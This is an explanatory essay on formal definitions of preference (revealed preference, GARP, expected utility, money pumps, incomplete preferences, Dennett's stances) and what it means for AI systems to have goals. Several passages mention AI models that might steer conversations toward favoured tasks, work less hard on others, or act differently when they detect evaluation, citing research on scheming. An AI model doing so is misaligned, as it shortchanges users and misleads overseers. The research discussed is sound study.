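# Can preferences be defined rigorously? Formal definitions, anthropomorphism and the goals of artificial agents

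## What it means to say that an agent prefers something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation. The agent, which may be a person, a committee or perhaps a machine, ranks one thing above another. Preferring therefore differs from liking, which needs no comparison, and "Ana prefers tea" describes Ana's ranking rather than claiming that tea is better. Economics, moral philosophy and decision theory all use some version of this characterisation, and so do researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). They write about learning human preferences and about what a model prefers, and it is not obvious that the word means the same thing in both phrases.

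An engineer might describe a thermostat set to 20 degrees as a temperature sensor wired to a switch. The person who installed it might say its job is to keep the room near 20 degrees. On a cold morning, almost anybody might say that it "wants" the room warmer. All three descriptions lead to the same prediction, that the heating will come on. The last one sounds like a figure of speech, but it is surprisingly hard to say what would make it literally true.

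Some goal fits the behaviour of anything that has outputs, so fitting the behaviour is certainly not enough to show that a system prefers something. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that one can credit even a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They conclude that whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on what the observer has already decided to count as meaningful.

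### Orderings, utilities, rewards and policies

The thermostat can illustrate four formal terms that recur in this subject. Suppose the room can settle at 17, 20 or 26 degrees. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes by which ones an agent would choose over others. The owner of the house likes 20 best and would rather put on a sweater than be too hot, so her ordering is 20 ≻ 17 ≻ 26, where "≻" means "is preferred to". The thermostat's ordering, if it has one, is less complete. It moves the room towards 20 from either side, but it never faces a choice between 17 and 26, so its behaviour gives no ranking of those two.

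A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For the owner, 2, 1 and 0 will do for 20, 17 and 26 degrees. So will 100, 7 and −3, because only the order counts. (Such a function exists only if the ordering covers every pair of outcomes and never runs in a circle.) The sizes of the gaps start to matter once there is risk. Imagine that the owner must pick between a reliable boiler that holds the room at 17 and an erratic one that gives 20 degrees half the time and 26 the other half. If she goes by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, the two sets of numbers give different advice:

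- With 2, 1 and 0, the erratic boiler is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, exactly as much as the reliable one.
- With 100, 7 and −3, it is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × (−3) = 48.5 against 7, and she should take it without hesitation.

So her attitude to gambles tells us something that her ranking of sure outcomes doesn't. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developed methods for inferring it. None of these numbers measures pleasure, although "utility" once meant pleasure. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use only rankings. From then on, the ranking was basic and the numbers only represented it.

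A *reward function* assigns numbers to situations and actions. Engineers use it to state a goal in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. For the heating, it might give one point for every minute the room spends between 19 and 21 degrees and subtract a small amount each time the controller turns on the boiler. Unlike the owner's utility function, which scores where the room ends up, the reward function scores every step along the way.

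A *policy* is a complete rule stating what a system does in every situation. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy gives one for a simple thermostat. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. The situation therefore has to include whether the heat is already on, since at 20 degrees the heat may be on or off. The rule contains no goal. An engineer could well arrive at it by training a controller on the reward function above, because this policy keeps the room in the band with few restarts, but could also copy it from a heating manual without ever writing down a reward. An observer in the room sees only what the policy does, and has to infer any preference from that behavior.

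### Three things that "prefers" can mean

Some people who say that an agent prefers 20 degrees to 17 mean only that it reliably chooses 20 when offered both. Much of economics uses "prefer" this way, at least officially. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the view that preferences only re-describe behaviour. This definition is convenient for machines because it makes no claim about their inner lives. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models (the systems behind chatbots) by having them choose tasks and then carry them out. They defined a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task, expressly to avoid the question of whether AIs are conscious. A working thermostat would also have preferences in this sense, if switching a boiler on counts as choosing.

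Others mean a mental state that exists before the choice and helps to cause it. Dietrich and List defend this position, called mentalism, and argue that preferences, like electrons, are real and explain what we observe, even though nobody observes them directly. One argument for mentalism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose the owner turns the dial to 26 because she thinks the thermostat reads six degrees too high. Her choice alone suggests that she prefers 26, and we have to take her belief into account to see that she still prefers 20. Another argument is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize to win in a lottery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists attribute preferences to humans and maybe to higher animals, but not to machines, plants or institutions, which may still behave as if they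 had them. But a mentalist need not rule machines out in advance. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat it as an open question whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and examine the models' internal representations and dispositions to act.

Finally, saying that an agent "prefers" something can be a way to predict what it will do. McCarthy called ascribing wants to a machine *legitimate* when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He considered this legitimate, partly to be provocative, but admitted that it helps little because anyone can understand a thermostat without it.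 Such ascriptions are more useful for a computer that many users share. If it won't run somebody's program, a technician may guess that the system "believes" the user's quota is exhausted, and can often test the guess with very little knowledge of the internals.

The boundaries between these meanings are not sharp. Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects the choice between behaviour and mind and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and that many different mechanisms could produce. The distinctions hardly matter in daily life for the owner of the house, because her liking for 20 degrees shows in her choices, causes them, and lets her family predict them. For a machine, one meaning can apply without the others. We can find a reliable pattern in its behaviour, or forecast it usefully, without agreeing on whether it has a mind.

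### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known account of the forecasting idea. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do.

From the *physical stance*, the predictor works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. This always works in principle but is often hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, the predictor ignores the mechanism and assumes that the system will behave as its designers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if the clock is broken or too cold to work. From the *intentional stance*, the predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts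 that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Any of the three stances works for a thermostat, but the intentional stance is usually the only practical one for someone playing against a chess computer. The player might predict that the machine will leave a knight alone because it "knows" that it would lose a rook by taking it. Such predictions are imprecise, but they narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

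Dennett anticipated the problem of the rock with the example of a lectern. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that this is no reason to credit the lectern with beliefs and desires, because doing so adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

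One objection to this reply is that, if predictive gain is the test, the thermostat seems to have a goal for the householder, who needs the shortcut, but not for the engineer, who doesn't. Dennett responds that we choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He adapts an objection of Robert Nozick's about Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett argues that Martians who saw only the physics would miss something, because countless other movements, even another person's, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Only a description in terms of beliefs and desires picks out what those movements have in common.

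Dennett concludes that thermostats and people differ in degree, though enormously. A thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so its "belief" is barely about temperature. A person has so many connections to the world that almost no such substitution would work. Philosophers now call the broader family of views *interpretationism*. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, and consciousness is not required. Anyone who thinks that wanting something requires a richer kind of mind will find this definition far too broad.

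### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human-like motives or mental states to something without adequate grounds. If Dennett is right, a householder may have adequate grounds, though very thin ones, for saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, so saying this need not be anthropomorphism. The householder would have no grounds for expecting the thermostat to resent being turned down.

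The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this warning central to thinking about advanced AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks the reader to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small cluster. Even two people whose personalities seem very different are close together in this space, because their brains are nearly identical. We are used to judging differences between minds only on this human scale, so we attribute human motives to other things without grounds ("My car really didn't want to start this morning"). An alien's motives would be easier to guess than an AI's, because the alien would presumably have evolved and so might care about food, injury or offspring. An AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to maximise the number of paperclips, and Bostrom thinks such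 goals would be easier to build in than human-like ones. Greater intelligence need not make its goals more human either, according to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. McCarthy had similarly remarked in 1979 that human motivation has many accidental features that we might not want to program into machines.

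Bostrom warns against projecting *human* motives onto machines, but the paperclip machine in his example still has a definite goal. A more sceptical reader can ask whether people project that goal too.

Research on language models now faces a similar suspicion. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises studies of AI "scheming" for describing models as having beliefs, preferences and goals when the findings do not justify it. In one of its examples, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness", a phrase that suggests much more than an ability to classify transcripts. Dennett's strategy is also harder to use on language models than on dogs. We can more or less assume an animal's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and infer its beliefs from its actions.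 With a language model, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two will fit the same behaviour.

### Why the question matters for AI

People who build or oversee an AI system may need to know about its preferences for different purposes, and each meaning of the word "preference" suits some of those purposes better than others.

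One purpose is to learn what people want so that a machine can help them get it. For this, choices alone can mislead. A heating system that learned from its owner's dial settings would keep heating the room to 26 degrees for as long as she misjudged the thermometer. A second purpose is to find out what a machine is already pursuing. Wang and colleagues point out that models that favour some tasks may steer conversations towards them or work less hard on others, and that models' preferences may clash with those of their users. For this purpose a stable disposition may be enough, provided that it holds in untested situations. They also mention that preferences might ground claims about the welfare of AI systems, for which a stable disposition would probably not be enough. A third purpose is to give a machine a goal. An engineer can write a reward function without any theory of mind, but training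 produces a policy, and whether the resulting system "wants" what the reward function describes is the same question as for the thermostat, though more is at stake.

Four views of what preferences are matter here. The first holds that having preferences means choosing consistently, in a pattern that an ordering or a utility function can represent. The second identifies an agent's preferences with the goals that best explain its behaviour. The third holds that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation somebody chooses to adopt, not a fact about the world. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), states this view explicitly. The fourth holds that preferences are real features of a mind, but too imprecise for any exact ordering to capture fully.

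## The view that preferences are a pattern of consistent choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that the theory of consumer demand should start from what people buy, without any claim about the satisfaction they get from it. Economists came to call this approach *revealed preference*. Someone who takes tea when they could have had coffee reveals something about how they rank the two. On the strictest version of the view, having preferences is just choosing consistently enough.

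The definition relies on choices, which others can observe, rather than on private feelings. A shopper, a firm and a piece of software can all satisfy it. It also excludes some behaviour. Although one can attribute some goal to anything, even a rock, some sets of choices contradict every possible ranking of the options, and economists have worked out exactly which ones. Even critics acknowledge the definition's success. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences the bedrock of modern economics. They add that AI researchers have largely adopted it, since most methods for learning what people want assume that a utility or reward function lies behind their choices.

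### What shopping can reveal

Suppose Ana and Ben each spend 12 dollars a week on packets of tea and coffee.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Ana buys | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 dollar | 2 dollars | 10 tea, 1 coffee | 2 tea, 5 coffee |
| Week 2 | 2 dollars | 1 dollar | 5 tea, 2 coffee | 5 tea, 2 coffee |

In week 1, the basket that Ana buys in week 2 would have cost her 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 dollars. She could afford it but bought ten teas and a coffee instead, so she reveals a preference for the week 1 basket. Her choice in week 2 doesn't contradict this, because by then the week 1 basket costs 21 dollars.

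Ben's choices are harder to make sense of. He buys mostly coffee when coffee is expensive and mostly tea when tea is expensive. In week 1 he could have bought his week 2 basket for 9 dollars, and in week 2 he could have bought his week 1 basket for 9 dollars. Each time he turned down the cheaper basket, so his choices rank each basket above the other.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends this check to any number of purchases. Write pₜ for the prices on occasion t, xₜ for the basket bought then, and pₜ·x for the cost of a basket x at those prices. If pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, the shopper could have afforded xₛ when buying xₜ, and so directly reveals that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ. These comparisons can form chains. GARP requires that whenever a chain leads from xₜ down to xₛ, xₜ cost at least as much as xₛ at the prices on occasion s, that is, pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ. Otherwise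 the shopper could have bought xₜ on occasion s for less than they spent on xₛ.

Sydney Afriat connected this condition to utility in 1967. By Afriat's theorem, as Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets it out, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a utility function for which every basket was the best that the shopper could afford at the time. (The function must be one on which some nearby basket is always better, since a shopper who was indifferent to everything could buy anything.) The check amounts to finding a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

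uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

For Ana this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 9λ₂. Both hold when u₁ = 3, u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. For Ben it gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding Ben's two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λ₁ and λ₂ can satisfy, so no utility function over baskets fits his choices.

Ana's numbers also give a utility function, which scores a basket of t teas and c coffees by the smaller of t + 2c − 9 and 2t + c − 12. Nothing she could afford in either week scores higher than what she bought. But other numbers pass the check too. With u₁ = 9 and λ₁ = 3, the score becomes the smaller of 3t + 6c − 27 and 2t + c − 12, which fits her shopping equally well. The first function implies that she would swap her ten teas and one coffee for six teas and four coffees, because the new basket scores 4 and the old one 3. The second implies that she wouldn't, because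 the new basket scores 4 and the old one 9. The theorem guarantees that some utility function exists, but many functions fit two weeks of shopping.

### Reading utility off gambles

GARP concerns sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 covers lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. It rests on four axioms, which Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists as follows:

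- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when we mix both with the same third lottery. For any probability p above 0 and below 1, it prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".
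- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to scale and origin. We can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but any other change would make the function misdescribe some choice between lotteries.

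To measure the homeowner's utilities for the thermostat settings, we first fix the scale and origin by assigning 1 to 20 degrees, her favourite, and 0 to 26 degrees, her least favourite. We then offer her a choice between a certain 17 degrees and an erratic boiler that gives 20 degrees with probability p and 26 otherwise, and vary p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.8, her utility for 17 degrees is 0.8, since the boiler's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0. The earlier scales, 2, 1, 0 and 100, 7, −3, therefore describe two different people, one who is indifferent at p = 0.5 and one who is indifferent at about 0.1.

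Completeness guarantees that she has an answer to every question, and Continuity guarantees that there is a switching point to find. Independence lets us apply that answer to gambles she has never seen. For example, if we start with an even chance of 17 or 26 degrees and replace the 17 with its equivalent gamble, we get a 40 per cent chance of 20 degrees and a 60 per cent chance of 26. She should therefore prefer the original gamble to a 30 per cent chance of 20 and 26 otherwise. If she doesn't, she has broken an axiom, so we can test the numbers against her choices.

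Leonard Savage's theorem also constructs the agent's probabilities from its preferences. This partly answers the mentalist's objection that choices reflect beliefs as much as wants. An observer can separate the two if the agent satisfies Savage's axioms and the set of choices is rich enough, but a single turn of the dial provides far too little information.

### The case against going in circles

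The traditional reason to expect an agent to satisfy such axioms is the *money pump*. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean offers a new recruit three contracts. The recruit prefers a full professorship at 5,000 dollars to an associate professorship at 5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at 6,000, because in each case the prestige outweighs the small loss of pay. But the recruit prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the pay gap between them is larger. The recruit starts with the full professorship and swaps it for the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship again. The dean collects a 20-dollar bribe for each swap, so the recruit ends up with the original contract and 60 dollars less.

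A recruit who foresaw the whole scheme would escape by stopping at the assistant post, because the last swap would only bring back the original contract at a cost. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first asks for 20 dollars to leave the full professorship in place and make no more offers. If the recruit refuses, the dean will offer the associate post in exchange, and if the recruit refuses that too, the assistant post. The recruit reasons backwards. At the last offer, the recruit would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. At the offer before it, refusing would therefore lead to the assistant post, so the recruit would take the associate post. That makes the first choice one between the associate post and the full professorship minus 20 dollars. Provided that 20 dollars doesn't outweigh the prestige, the recruit pays, even though refusing all three offers would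 have kept the full professorship for free.

Gustafsson concludes that circular preferences are irrational, whether or not anyone ever meets such a dean. Many writers on AI safety instead predict that sufficiently advanced systems won't have circular preferences. This prediction needs a reason why the systems would lose them. Training could supply one, since a system graded on results will tend to score lower if it spends resources to get back to where it started. But this is a fact about how engineers train a system, and no theorem about preferences includes it.

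### Anything at all maximises something

Ben's apparently contradictory shopping choices are consistent if he cares about the week in which he gets a basket as well as what is in it. He can prefer coffee in week 1 and tea in week 2. Likewise, the recruit could value an afternoon of swapping contracts with the dean above a quiet afternoon with the same contract.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah generalised this to any policy in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He defines the utility U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, where a history is the complete record of what has happened so far. The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the policy perfectly maximises U. The construction works for a chess program, a broken thermostat, and a robot that twitches at random. The twitching robot may have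 detailed preferences over histories, as AI Impacts suggested in 2021, much as a traveller whom an airline believes it has money-pumped may be content.

Shah was criticising an argument that if a system is intelligent, we cannot exploit it, so it maximises expected utility, and therefore it pursues goals in the world, perhaps ruthlessly. The last step fails if maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour at all. The definition of preference faces a different problem, which is that a utility function that merely lists what an agent does has no predictive value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits these choices puts apples above oranges, and we could use it to guess what the person will buy tomorrow. Another that also fits them assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases, and we cannot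 use it to predict tomorrow's.

### Who decides what counts as an outcome

Defenders of the consistency view reply that nobody should allow outcomes like these. *A simple toy coherence theorem* makes the reply precise in a deterministic setting where only the final state has value. Suppose a controller can set a room to 17, 20 or 26 degrees at every step, and only the temperature at the end of the day matters. The controller always leaves the temperature unchanged. Starting from 17 degrees, it could have reached 20 or 26 but stays, so 17 must be at least as good as the other two. The same reasoning applies from 20 and from 26. All three temperatures must then be equally good, so the controller isn't pursuing any final temperature.

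So when outcomes are limited to final states, some behaviour does fail the test. The post shows that the policies that fail are those whose contradictory choices link all the final states. According to the post, allowing rewards along the way can make any policy optimal, but coherence was always about utility "over some specific stuff". That seems mathematically right to me, though the theorem is a toy, and its proof fails once the agent is uncertain what state it is in. It also leaves open who chooses what the utility is over.

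In the toy theorem, the theorist does so by stipulation. In Ana and Ben's case, the economist who drew up the table decided that a packet of tea is the same good in both weeks.

Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. A traveller might prefer staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but the traveller explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and merely restful when the alternative is Rome. Under Gustafsson's rule, the traveller is allowed to care about being a coward, so "at home, as a coward" and "at home, no coward" are different outcomes and the preferences are not circular. The rule does not allow the traveller to distinguish outcomes merely because the alternatives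 were different. Nor does it allow the recruit to count "the full professorship minus 20 dollars, when I could have had it for free" as a special outcome worth avoiding.

The rule is sensible, but an observer can't apply it just by watching an agent choose. The observer must also decide which differences the agent may reasonably care about. That is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what an agent wants or how rational it is that observation alone can't supply. We hardly notice making it about people, because we share most of their concerns, but we have less to go on with an unfamiliar machine. An engineer who trained a controller on evening temperatures has a good reason to test it for preferences over them, but that reason comes from the training, not from the controller's choices.

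### Options that cannot be compared

People dispute completeness more than any other axiom. The thermostat had a gap in its ranking only where it never faced a choice, but people seem to lack rankings even for choices they do face. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. The two options may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*.

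Thornley shows that a person who sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other need not be indifferent between them, although a behaviourist might conclude that they are, since the person has to do something. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, an extra dollar in either pot will decide your choice. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well not help. This insensitivity to small improvements marks a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one gap has no utility function of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind. The test uses only choices, so in principle a behaviourist can recognise gaps too, although telling them apart from random error would take many repetitions.

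Can a money pump punish gaps? The simplest attempt lets the owner of the egg trade it for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. She might accept both trades and lose a dollar, but nothing in her preferences forces her to. Gustafsson therefore builds a stricter pump. The owner knows in advance that a trader will make these offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay one dollar.
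2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

Suppose she avoids any option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. At offer 4 she could go either way, because a one-dollar difference doesn't make her prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave her with the album minus a dollar, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and again she could go either way. Refusing offer 1 might therefore leave her with the egg minus two dollars, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus one dollar, so she accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for nothing.

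Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. If the owner follows this policy and refuses to pay one dollar, she won't later pay two, so refusing is safe. Thornley argues that the policy protects her against every money pump for Completeness. It also never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them.

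The main question is whether options that are no longer available may influence a choice. Gustafsson assumes that they may not, because by the time of offer 2 the one-dollar deal is a sunk cost. Thornley needs only that an advanced system could follow the policy and would have good reason to, which is much easier to grant than that rationality permits it. After refusing to pay one dollar, the owner reliably takes the album over the egg minus two dollars, where otherwise she might have taken either. This is awkward for a strict behaviourist, who must say either that her preferences have changed or that the outcomes she cares about include what she turned down earlier, which brings histories back into the description.

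This matters because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness, though his argument against circular preferences does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Thornley and add that, for many utility functions, choosing in full accordance with the axioms takes more computation than any realistic agent could perform. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function at best approximates what a person prefers. Defenders of the consistency view can accommodate this by requiring only a partial ranking whose gaps could be filled in without contradiction. Some researchers would even build such gaps into machines on purpose.

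### From pass or fail to a score

An agent either passes or fails GARP, and one that makes a single inconsistent choice in a thousand fails along with Ben. Andrews, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes using theorems like Afriat's to score AI systems, and perhaps to train them. The method generates artificial choice problems, puts them to a language model, and measures how far its answers are from fitting *some* utility function, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Because the axioms are necessary and sufficient, a model that satisfies them would also pass any other test of that kind of rationality run on the same answers.

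For shopping problems, the score is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. To compute it, we multiply every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1 when deciding which baskets the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest e below which no contradictions remain. Ben's rejected baskets cost 9 dollars out of a 12-dollar budget, so his contradiction disappears once e falls below 0.75. His index is 0.75 and his penalty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while Ana's penalty is zero.

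The index can give a perfect score of 1 to choices that violate GARP. Suppose Ben had bought four teas and four coffees in week 1, a basket that costs exactly 12 dollars in both weeks. He would still violate GARP, because he passed up the week 2 basket when it cost only 9 dollars, then chose it when he could just afford the week 1 basket. But shrinking the budget even slightly removes the second comparison, so his index is 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties have zero probability if the prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, each choice depends only on its own prices and income, and the model always spends its whole budget. Indices based on how much a money pump could extract avoid this flaw, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes them awkward for training.

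Andrews treats beliefs in a similar way. A model that gives both rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance will lose ten cents per dollar staked to anyone who bets against both, and this guaranteed loss is its penalty. A third test checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can jointly explain a model's investments under uncertainty. Andrews found no published use of such a test on a language model, although several groups have tested the consistency of models' stated values in other ways.

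Someone still has to decide what counts as the same choice. Andrews would require a model to be consistent within an assigned role, such as weather forecaster, but not across roles. Andrews would also count it against the model if rewording a problem changed its answer. Both rules are reasonable, but they come from Andrews rather than from the model. Andrews also stresses that a model could score perfectly and still have terrible aims, because the axioms don't restrict which utility function its choices fit.

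## The view that preferences are the goals that best explain behaviour

The tests for consistent choice start with a chooser, a list of options and a record of what the chooser picked. But a physical description of the world doesn't specify which things are choosers. With an odd organism or a large computer network, we may not know where the chooser is, or which of its movements are choices. Some researchers therefore start from the physical system. They consider all the goals it might have, and define its preferences as the goals that best explain what it is or does.

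Some goal fits any behaviour, even a rock's, so this view works only if "best" is defined strictly. Researchers have tried requiring that a goal be simple, that it explain the behaviour better than a mechanical description does, or that it predict the behaviour better than chance.

### Preferences for any pattern of cells

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, gave the most general version of this view. Preference utilitarianism is the moral view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies everyone's preferences most in total. Earlier formal versions take a list of agents and their utility functions as given, and treat the agents as standing outside the world, like the players of a board game. Oesterheld wanted the agents to be made of the same stuff as everything else, and so needed a rule for deciding which parts of the world have which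 preferences.

The world in this scheme is a *cellular automaton*, a collection of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, with a rule that determines the state of all the cells at each time step from their state at the previous one. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. A *structure* is any finite set of cells together with their states at a given step. A person in such a world would be a structure, and so would a stone, half a stone, or a person plus the nearest chair. A utility function u assigns a number to each complete history of the world.

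To ask whether a structure "wants" u, Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose the structure in order to maximise u, and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. It is high when the structure promotes u and few alternatives would do so equally well. Entropy (roughly, disorder) increases almost everywhere, whatever structure is present, so a chooser who wanted to maximise it would have little reason to pick one structure over another. Rising entropy around a structure is therefore hardly any evidence that increasing entropy is the structure's goal.

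P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests Ray Solomonoff's simplicity prior, which favours goals with low *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning those that a short computer program can specify. Each extra bit of program length roughly halves a goal's weight. Dividing by P(structure), a total over all goals, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that eight structures could have occupied some group of cells, and that only three goals are possible:

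- Only the actual structure achieves goal A. The prior is 1/4 and the chooser would pick this structure with probability 1, so the product is 1/4.
- Four of the eight structures, including the actual one, achieve goal B. The prior is 1/4 and the chooser would pick this structure with probability 1/4, so the product is 1/16.
- The third "goal" is indifference, which scores every history the same. The prior is 1/2 and the chooser would pick this structure with probability 1/8, so the product is again 1/16.

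The products add up to 3/8. Dividing by that gives a probability of 2/3 for goal A and 1/6 for each of the others.

The example leaves out a fourth goal, that these cells should have exactly this pattern at exactly this step. A chooser with that goal would also pick the actual structure for certain, so the goal fits as well as goal A. Every structure has a goal like this, just as every policy maximises Shah's utility function that rewards whatever the policy does. Only the prior counts against such a goal, because a program that spells out the whole pattern of any sizeable structure will be long.

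Oesterheld then defines the welfare of a structure in a history h as a weighted sum over all utility functions:

welfare = Σᵤ P(u | structure) × u(h).

If achieving a goal counts as 1 and failing as 0, a history that achieves A but not B gives the structure in the example a welfare of 2/3, and one that achieves B but not A gives it 1/6. Oesterheld judges a whole history by adding up the welfare of every structure at every step, which doesn't require a list of agents. For stones and random patterns, nearly all the weight should fall on indifference, which doesn't affect the comparison between two histories.

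Such a sum is usually called expected utility, which suggests that there is also an *actual* utility that we are unsure of. Oesterheld concedes that here there isn't one. We only imagine that the structure has true intentions, and the structure itself is all there is. This makes P(u | structure) a strange sort of probability, because no test could settle whether the structure "really" has goal A, whereas a test could settle whether a patient with a two-thirds chance of having flu has it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a more confident conclusion from similar premises. It accepts Dennett's criterion and therefore treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent.

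Oesterheld lists several other problems. Nobody can compute the sums, even for a small automaton, and applying them to our world would require complete information about every particle. The chooser needs a theory of rational choice, which philosophers still dispute, and both priors are ultimately subjective. Trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Comparing utilities between people is an old difficulty too, because u and 2u represent the same preferences but 2u counts twice as much in the sum.

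### Where the preferences are

In an essay on preference utilitarianism, the blogger niplav (2023) argues that any such theory has to say which physical structures have preferences and where in those structures the preferences are. If behaviour is the only evidence, niplav argues, then every physical system has preferences and any system in equilibrium has apparently satisfied them, which niplav considers clearly nonsensical. Relying on intuition to identify agents doesn't help much, because evolution looks a lot like an agent, yet few people think we are obliged to satisfy its apparent preference by making and storing huge quantities of DNA. Restricting the theory to humans still leaves the problem of finding the computation in the brain that constitutes a preference. If we infer people's preferences from their choices without allowing for some irrationality, we will conclude that everyone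 always satisfies their preferences perfectly.

Oesterheld can answer the last point, because a structure can be well suited to a goal and still fail to bring it about. On the first point, Oesterheld accepts that everything has some probability of having some goal, and relies on objects such as pebbles getting very little weight. This reply is coherent, but nobody can compute the weights to check that they are small.

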